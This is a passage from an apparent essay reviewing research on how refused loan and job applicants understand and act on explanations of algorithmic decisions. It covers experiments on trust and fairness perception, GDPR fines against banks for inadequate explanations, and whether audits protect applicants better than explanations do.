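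Applicants can still misread counterfactual explanations. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a loan applicant assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats an older criticism, that a counterfactual shows people what they need to achieve but not how to achieve it. "38 percent" is a clear target, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which of her debts to pay off first.

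Narrative explanations are easier to like than to evaluate. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers said they could act on AI-written feedback about hiring decisions, but their impression doesn't show that acting on it would get anyone a job.

### Noticing unfair treatment

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Participants saw the predictions of a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Among the profiles they saw, it predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. In one version, the profiles included each applicant's sex. In the other, they included the applicant's university, and the model marked down people from women's colleges. Some participants also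 saw how much each factor had contributed to the prediction.

These attributions helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used sex openly, but not when it used colleges. In both versions, people who saw the attributions approved fewer women than people who didn't. Even those who could see the model's bias were more inclined to accept its biased predictions, perhaps because the attributions made them easier to rationalise.

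In the college version, participants who had the attributions became more likely to call the model unfair, and approved more women, once the researchers also told them about the bias. A refused applicant can't detect such a bias from her own letter.

The participants were judging strangers, as a loan officer does. A woman who went to a women's college might be quicker to suspect the model if her own refusal letter mentioned her college. Explanations designed to reveal unfairness may also work better than ordinary attributions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement when 48 people made parole decisions with explanations derived from formal definitions of fairness, though the sample is small.

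People react strongly when an explanation openly admits discrimination. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 200 people read about an AI system's hiring decision. They rated the decision as more unfair when the explanation was discriminatory than when it cited experience or when there was no explanation. The type of explanation accounted for about a third of the variation in their ratings (partial η² = 0.33). But the paper notes that real employers would not give such an explanation, because they would be admitting illegal conduct.

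### What people prefer and what helps them

Much of the research on styles of explanation measures what people think of them. In an early example, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, among other things. They compared four styles:

- the influence of each input, which is a kind of attribution
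- how much each input would have to change, which is a kind of counterfactual
- the most similar past case
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income

In interviews with 19 people, one participant praised the second style because it told a refused borrower what the alternatives were. Another complained that a statistic about women "gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with". But when the researchers showed 325 people either a single style or no explanation, the style made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. It mattered mainly to another 65 people, who saw all four styles side by side. A real applicant normally gets one letter, so the result from the 325 people is the better guide to how she would react.

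Newer studies also find clear preferences. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested explanations of the form "we would have refused you even if you had asked for a smaller loan". When the explanation for a refused loan also mentioned a second relevant factor, people found it more useful than the bare version 80 percent of the time. The test didn't show whether the longer version helped them do anything.

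Studies that measure performance have had mixed results. *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes that people tend to rate counterfactuals highly, but that in one earlier study counterfactuals improved performance hardly more than other explanations did. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), one experiment found that counterfactuals made people better at predicting an app's decisions in new cases. In another experiment, counterfactuals didn't improve people's own knowledge of the subject, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

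An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued explanations of the software's advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. A loan officer who did the same would be less likely to notice a mistyped debt ratio.

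None of these experiments tested whether a better explanation helped more people get a loan after a real lender had refused them. The table's entries on doing better next time therefore rest on calculations about models, not on borrowers' experience.

### Empty and false explanations

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she should go first.

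*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes Langer's experiment and tests for the same effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for someone who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten who got no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten who got an empty explanation did, after the app told them, in effect, that the salad was best because the algorithm had calculated it. Four of the ten who got a real explanation also chose it. Trust was also similar with the empty and real explanations. The groups were too small to prove much, but a refusal letter with an empty explanation could plausibly work the same way.

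*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found a larger increase in trust in a loan task. People's average trust in a simulated loan approval system rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive explanations, which is good only if the system deserves that trust.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They showed groups of 25 people a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics exam problems, which the participants mostly couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57 percent of them, and people who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 66 percent.

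Palod and colleagues call one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative, though in their results these arguments did help people somewhat. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61 to 75 percent, while acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from roughly 53 to 58 percent. When people saw arguments both for and against each answer, they accepted 68 percent of the correct answers and only about 47 percent of the wrong ones. A bank could try this by giving its loan officers the case for and against a refusal.

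Bad explanations don't always make people trust or follow an AI. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised people's stated trust, and that poor ones lowered it for a moderately accurate system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had done well. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of what a software agent did lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long.

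These findings may be compatible if people judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense in human terms, regardless of how accurate it was. Whether an explanation makes sense is a poor test of a refusal letter, because an applicant could accept "your debts are too high" even if debts didn't lower the score, or dismiss "age of automobile" as absurd even if it did.

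### What refused applicants have received

Regulators have found that some lenders don't know whether their explanations are true. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders hadn't checked whether their method for choosing the reasons in their notices was accurate. The CFPB told them to test it, and they reported on their efforts. The document doesn't state how many applicants had received wrong reasons, or whether any lender reconsidered a refusal.

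Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, records that Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros in May 2023. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When he asked why, the bank sent only general information about its scoring procedure and nothing about his own case, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*.

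A similar case in Hamburg led to a fine of 492,000 euros. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement by the city's data protection authority, describes a finance company whose software refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The company didn't answer them adequately when they asked for reasons. The authority reduced the fine because the company has since worked to improve how it handles such requests. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. The announcement doesn't report whether any of the customers got a card.

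These cases can't show how often an explanation leads a lender to correct a decision, because the regulators stepped in where explanations were missing or unchecked. A better test would compare how often lenders reverse a refusal after sending a full explanation with how often they do so after sending only a vague one. American notices might not do well, since *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports the criticism that they are rarely actionable or easy for consumers to use.

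### Would audits do better?

A refused applicant has to read the letter, check it against her own records and argue with the bank, often while short of time and money. An auditor can compare thousands of files and also change the model, which would help people who never complain. This is a practical version of Taylor's case for judging outcomes.

The CFPB's examiners provided good evidence for this view when they reviewed credit card lenders. They found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants, and that some scoring models contributed to the gap. They then used freely available software to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, an alternative seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

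But an audit doesn't settle any one person's case. Suppose clerks mistype one debt ratio in a hundred, equally often for every group. An audit that compares groups will find nothing wrong. An auditor who checks a sample of files against bank statements may be able to estimate the error rate, but will miss most of the people affected. An affected applicant can find the mistake in a minute if the bank gives her the figure it used.

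Job seekers also seem to want something they can use themselves. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 Americans who were looking for work to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They varied each feature at random and measured how much it raised the chance that someone would choose a system:

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
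|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | 28.7 |
| Wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued an explanation nearly twice as much as an audit, and a review slightly more than an explanation. They didn't value these features more when the system made more mistakes, so they may want them partly as a matter of respect. However, the choices were hypothetical and nobody had to prepare an appeal, so the results show what people would like to have but don't show what would protect them best.

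An applicant can't tell whether "debt ratio" was the main reason for her refusal, but an auditor with access to the model can test it, as the CFPB told the car lenders to do. If auditors did this, the applicant could rely on the stated reason and concentrate on whether the facts in the letter are right.

Audits also depend on a regulator that wants to carry them out and a law that requires lenders to act on the results. The examiners gave the card lenders these instructions before the CFPB dropped disparate-impact liability. That change did not remove the duty to send each refused applicant a notice.
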